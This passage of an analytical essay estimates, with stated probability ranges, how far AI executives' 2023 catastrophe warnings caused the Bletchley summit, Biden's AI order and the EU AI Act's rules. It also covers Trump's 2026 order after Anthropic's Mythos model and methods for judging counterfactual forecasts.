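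The order's early repeal is some evidence that executives' warnings did not reliably lead governments to act, but the executives' message had changed along with the president. Pérez-Urbina found that executives' positions moved apart after ChatGPT's release, and by May 2025 Altman was asking the Senate not to let regulation slow American companies down. Trump's party had already promised in July 2024 to repeal the order, so nothing executives said in 2025 could have caused the decision to repeal it.

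The reversal is better evidence about why policies last than about why they begin. Britain also changed its government in 2024, but the new ministers kept the AI Safety Institute and, according to Sunak, some of the team that had organised the Bletchley summit. The warnings of 2023 could have helped start both countries' policies, even though only Britain's survived.

The American case also suggests that the effect of a warning depends heavily on who hears it. Biden's staff already wanted to regulate technology companies, and Trump's did not. If officials in either White House had mostly made up their minds, a warning would have changed little there.

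### Mythos and Trump's order of June 2026

Trump's own order on frontier models followed a demonstration of one model's abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to *The Tides Turn*, an unsigned blog post about the order, the company said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every leading browser and operating system.

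The White House responded within weeks. Officials met companies about Mythos and similar models while considering an order on testing before release, according to May news stories reprinted by the advocacy group Encode. The Commerce Department agreed on voluntary tests with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind. According to *The Tides Turn*, Trump postponed an early draft of the order, which would have given the government 14 to 90 days to examine a model, because he feared it might hold America back against China. On 2 June he signed a voluntary version with a 30-day limit.

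Before the signing, Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, told Fox Business that the order might set out a process for future AIs that "also potentially create vulnerabilities", so that companies would release them only once they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". His reason was what a model could do, and he did not mention any executive's prediction. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the White House was "officially Mythos-pilled". His statement is weaker evidence, because he campaigns for regulation from outside the government and helps to run a network of political groups with ties to Anthropic.

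The effect of the model's abilities is hard to separate from the effect of Anthropic's statements, because officials learned about the abilities from Anthropic. But software makers could confirm a flaw by examining their own code, so officials didn't have to take the company's word. Anthropic had also held back a product it could have sold more widely, which made its concern more believable than a speech would have.

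The administration's history with Anthropic also suggests that Mythos's abilities mattered more than the warnings. Officials had heard Amodei's warnings for more than a year without adopting such a policy, and they were in a legal dispute with his company over military uses of its models. They had no obvious reason to start trusting him in April, but Mythos was new. Even so, if Anthropic had said nothing, the White House might have learned only later what such models could do, perhaps from an attack.

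The three company heads did join Mustafa Suleyman, by then at Microsoft, and many scientists that week in a letter asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen purchases. But the letter can't explain Trump's order. *The Tides Turn* dates the letter to the day after he signed the order, and the letter was about biological weapons, whereas the order mainly concerned cybersecurity.

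Less changed in this comparison than in the others, since the president, his party and the leading companies were the same in March 2026 as in June. It doesn't rule out other causes from that spring, including the progress of other companies' models. It suggests that demonstrated abilities can persuade a government when warnings have not. In 2023, Biden tried ChatGPT and worried about fakes and fraud, which he could see for himself. But no model of the time could demonstrate a catastrophic ability as convincingly as Mythos did, so anyone who wanted ministers to worry about catastrophe had to rely on predictions. The executives' warnings may therefore have mattered more in 2023 than they would have three years later.

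### The three policies without the warnings

Each range below is a judgement of the chance that the outcome would have happened anyway, given what is now known about 2023. The ranges assume that the three executives said nothing about catastrophe that year, in public or in private, but otherwise behaved as they did.

| Outcome | Chance without the warnings |
|---|---:|
| Britain hosts an international summit on AI safety by the end of 2023 | 25–60% |
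| Britain hosts one by the end of 2024 | 45–80% |
| If Britain hosts one in 2023, it concentrates on frontier models and includes the companies | 50–80% |
| Biden signs a broad order on AI by the end of 2023 | 80–95% |
| Biden signs one by the end of 2024 | 93–99% |
| The order makes developers of the largest models report to the government | 60–85% |
| The EU's AI Act includes binding rules for general-purpose AI models | 88–97% |
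| Negotiators agree the Act before the European elections of June 2024 | 85–95% |
| The Act has stricter rules for the most capable models | 60–85% |

**The Bletchley summit.** The range for the summit is wide mainly because it is unclear whether Sunak would have decided to hold it after hearing about the danger from people other than the executives. By mid-May he had received warnings from scientists and officials without announcing anything, which supports the lower end. But the G7 meeting and the Statement on AI Risk would still have come within the next two weeks, he still wanted an international role for Britain, and a dozen members of the European Parliament had already proposed a global summit. These points support the upper end.

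The range rises by 20 percentage points between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, which is a rough estimate of the chance that the warnings affected only the timing. It doesn't rise further because Sunak lost power in July 2024, so a summit delayed by a year would have depended on a new government.

Without the warnings, a summit might also have focused on something else, such as misinformation or economic growth. Multiplying the chance of a summit by the chance that it would have had a similar focus to Bletchley's gives a 13% to 48% chance of a very similar event in 2023. The warnings therefore probably mattered more to whether this particular summit happened than to whether any AI safety summit did.

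**Biden's order.** Biden would probably still have signed an order, because officials were already preparing one by June and their own explanations for it don't depend on the executives. It might have come later without the Bletchley summit as a deadline. If Biden had a 95% chance of signing in 2023 with a summit approaching and an 80% chance without one, then a 25% chance of a summit gives an overall chance of 84%, and a 60% chance of a summit gives 89%. So even a large disagreement about how likely Sunak was to hold a summit makes little difference to the estimate for the order.

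There is more doubt about its content. The duty to report on large models came from policy researchers and from negotiations with the companies, and Ben Buchanan had considered computing power important for years. The range depends mostly on whether officials would have accepted those proposals without hearing similar fears from company heads. It also assumes that company staff remained free to publish. If the lawyers had silenced them too, the July 2023 paper with the figure of 10^26 operations might have appeared without its industry authors, or not at all, and the range should be lower.

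All 27 EU governments had accepted the principle of regulating general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release, so the negotiations would almost certainly have covered it even if the executives had said nothing. It is less clear that the binding rules for foundation models would have survived. France, Germany and Italy nearly removed them in November 2023, and Parliament might have resisted less firmly if the warnings had not made the subject so prominent. But in their April letter, members of Parliament had promised such rules and given other reasons for them, which suggests that Parliament would have resisted just as firmly.

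Without the warnings, negotiators might have agreed on the EU AI Act earlier, because the debate about foundation models would have been quieter, or later, because they would have felt less pressure to finish. It is less certain that the Act would have included stricter rules for the most capable models, because Spain's drafters probably took their original threshold from Biden's order or from the same paper that had influenced it. The recital's borrowed phrase about control would have been very unlikely to appear without a summit like Bletchley.

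### Are the ranges only guesses?

A sceptic can fairly call these figures guesses. Fearon admits that imagined cases offer no formal way to calculate the risk of error, unlike a statistical study of many real ones. Levy compares the task to forecasting, which experts often do badly. Levy also notes that some scholars insist history could easily have gone differently, then describe with great confidence what would have happened next. People also tend to think an event was more likely once they know it happened, and this hindsight bias may have made all the ranges in the table too high.

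Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, defend using numbers to answer counterfactual questions. They interviewed 15 experts on relations between the United States and China, read the work of many others and sorted the opinions into four schools of thought. They estimated how likely each school would consider five possible futures, and how those estimates would change if any of four past events had gone differently. One supposed turning point was America's failure to press Taiwan consistently to strengthen its defences. They estimated that the school most worried about China would lower its estimate of the chance of a Chinese military attack within ten years only from 39% to 32% if Taiwan had been better defended.

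Scoblic and colleagues estimated what experts believed, mostly from the experts' statements and writings, so their figures don't show what would have happened. They acknowledge that some people will find it meaningless to put numbers on opinions, but reply that "purism carries opportunity costs". Numbers help show which disagreements are worth having. For 2023, people could argue at length about how Altman's testimony affected Biden without changing the estimated chance of an order by much, but new evidence about what Sunak was planning before 24 May could move the range for the summit by 30 points.

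Researchers can also test how well people reason about what would have happened if something had been different. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran the FOCUS programme, in which hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations, because a simulation can be run again with one thing changed. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a similar test for AI systems that uses Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. The AI system receives a report on the state of the game and answers questions about its future, and the program then continues the game and scores the answers. A good record in such tests would be a reason to trust a forecaster's judgement about 2023, although real governments are much more complex than these games.

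Even rough ranges must be consistent with each other. A summit can't be less likely by the end of 2024 than by the end of 2023, and a summit much like Bletchley can't be more likely than a summit of any kind. Under these ranges, the executives also can't be given equal credit for all three policies, because the highest figure for a summit in 2023 is well below the lowest figure for an order that year.

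Without the warnings, the chance of losing the policy is 40–75% for the summit in 2023, 5–20% for the order that year, and 3–12% for the EU's binding rules. Adding these gives an expected loss of about 0.5 to 1.1 of the three policies. The sum is valid even though the policies influenced one another, because averages can be added whether or not the events are connected. The summit accounts for more than half of the total wherever in these ranges the true figures lie.

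Readers can choose different numbers, but the more extreme claims require some surprising ones. If the warnings produced all three policies, then without them the EU would probably have dropped rules its governments had already agreed to pursue. To believe that the warnings made no difference, a reader has to think Sunak was almost certain to hold the same summit in the same year, although nobody has produced a plan for it from before he heard them.
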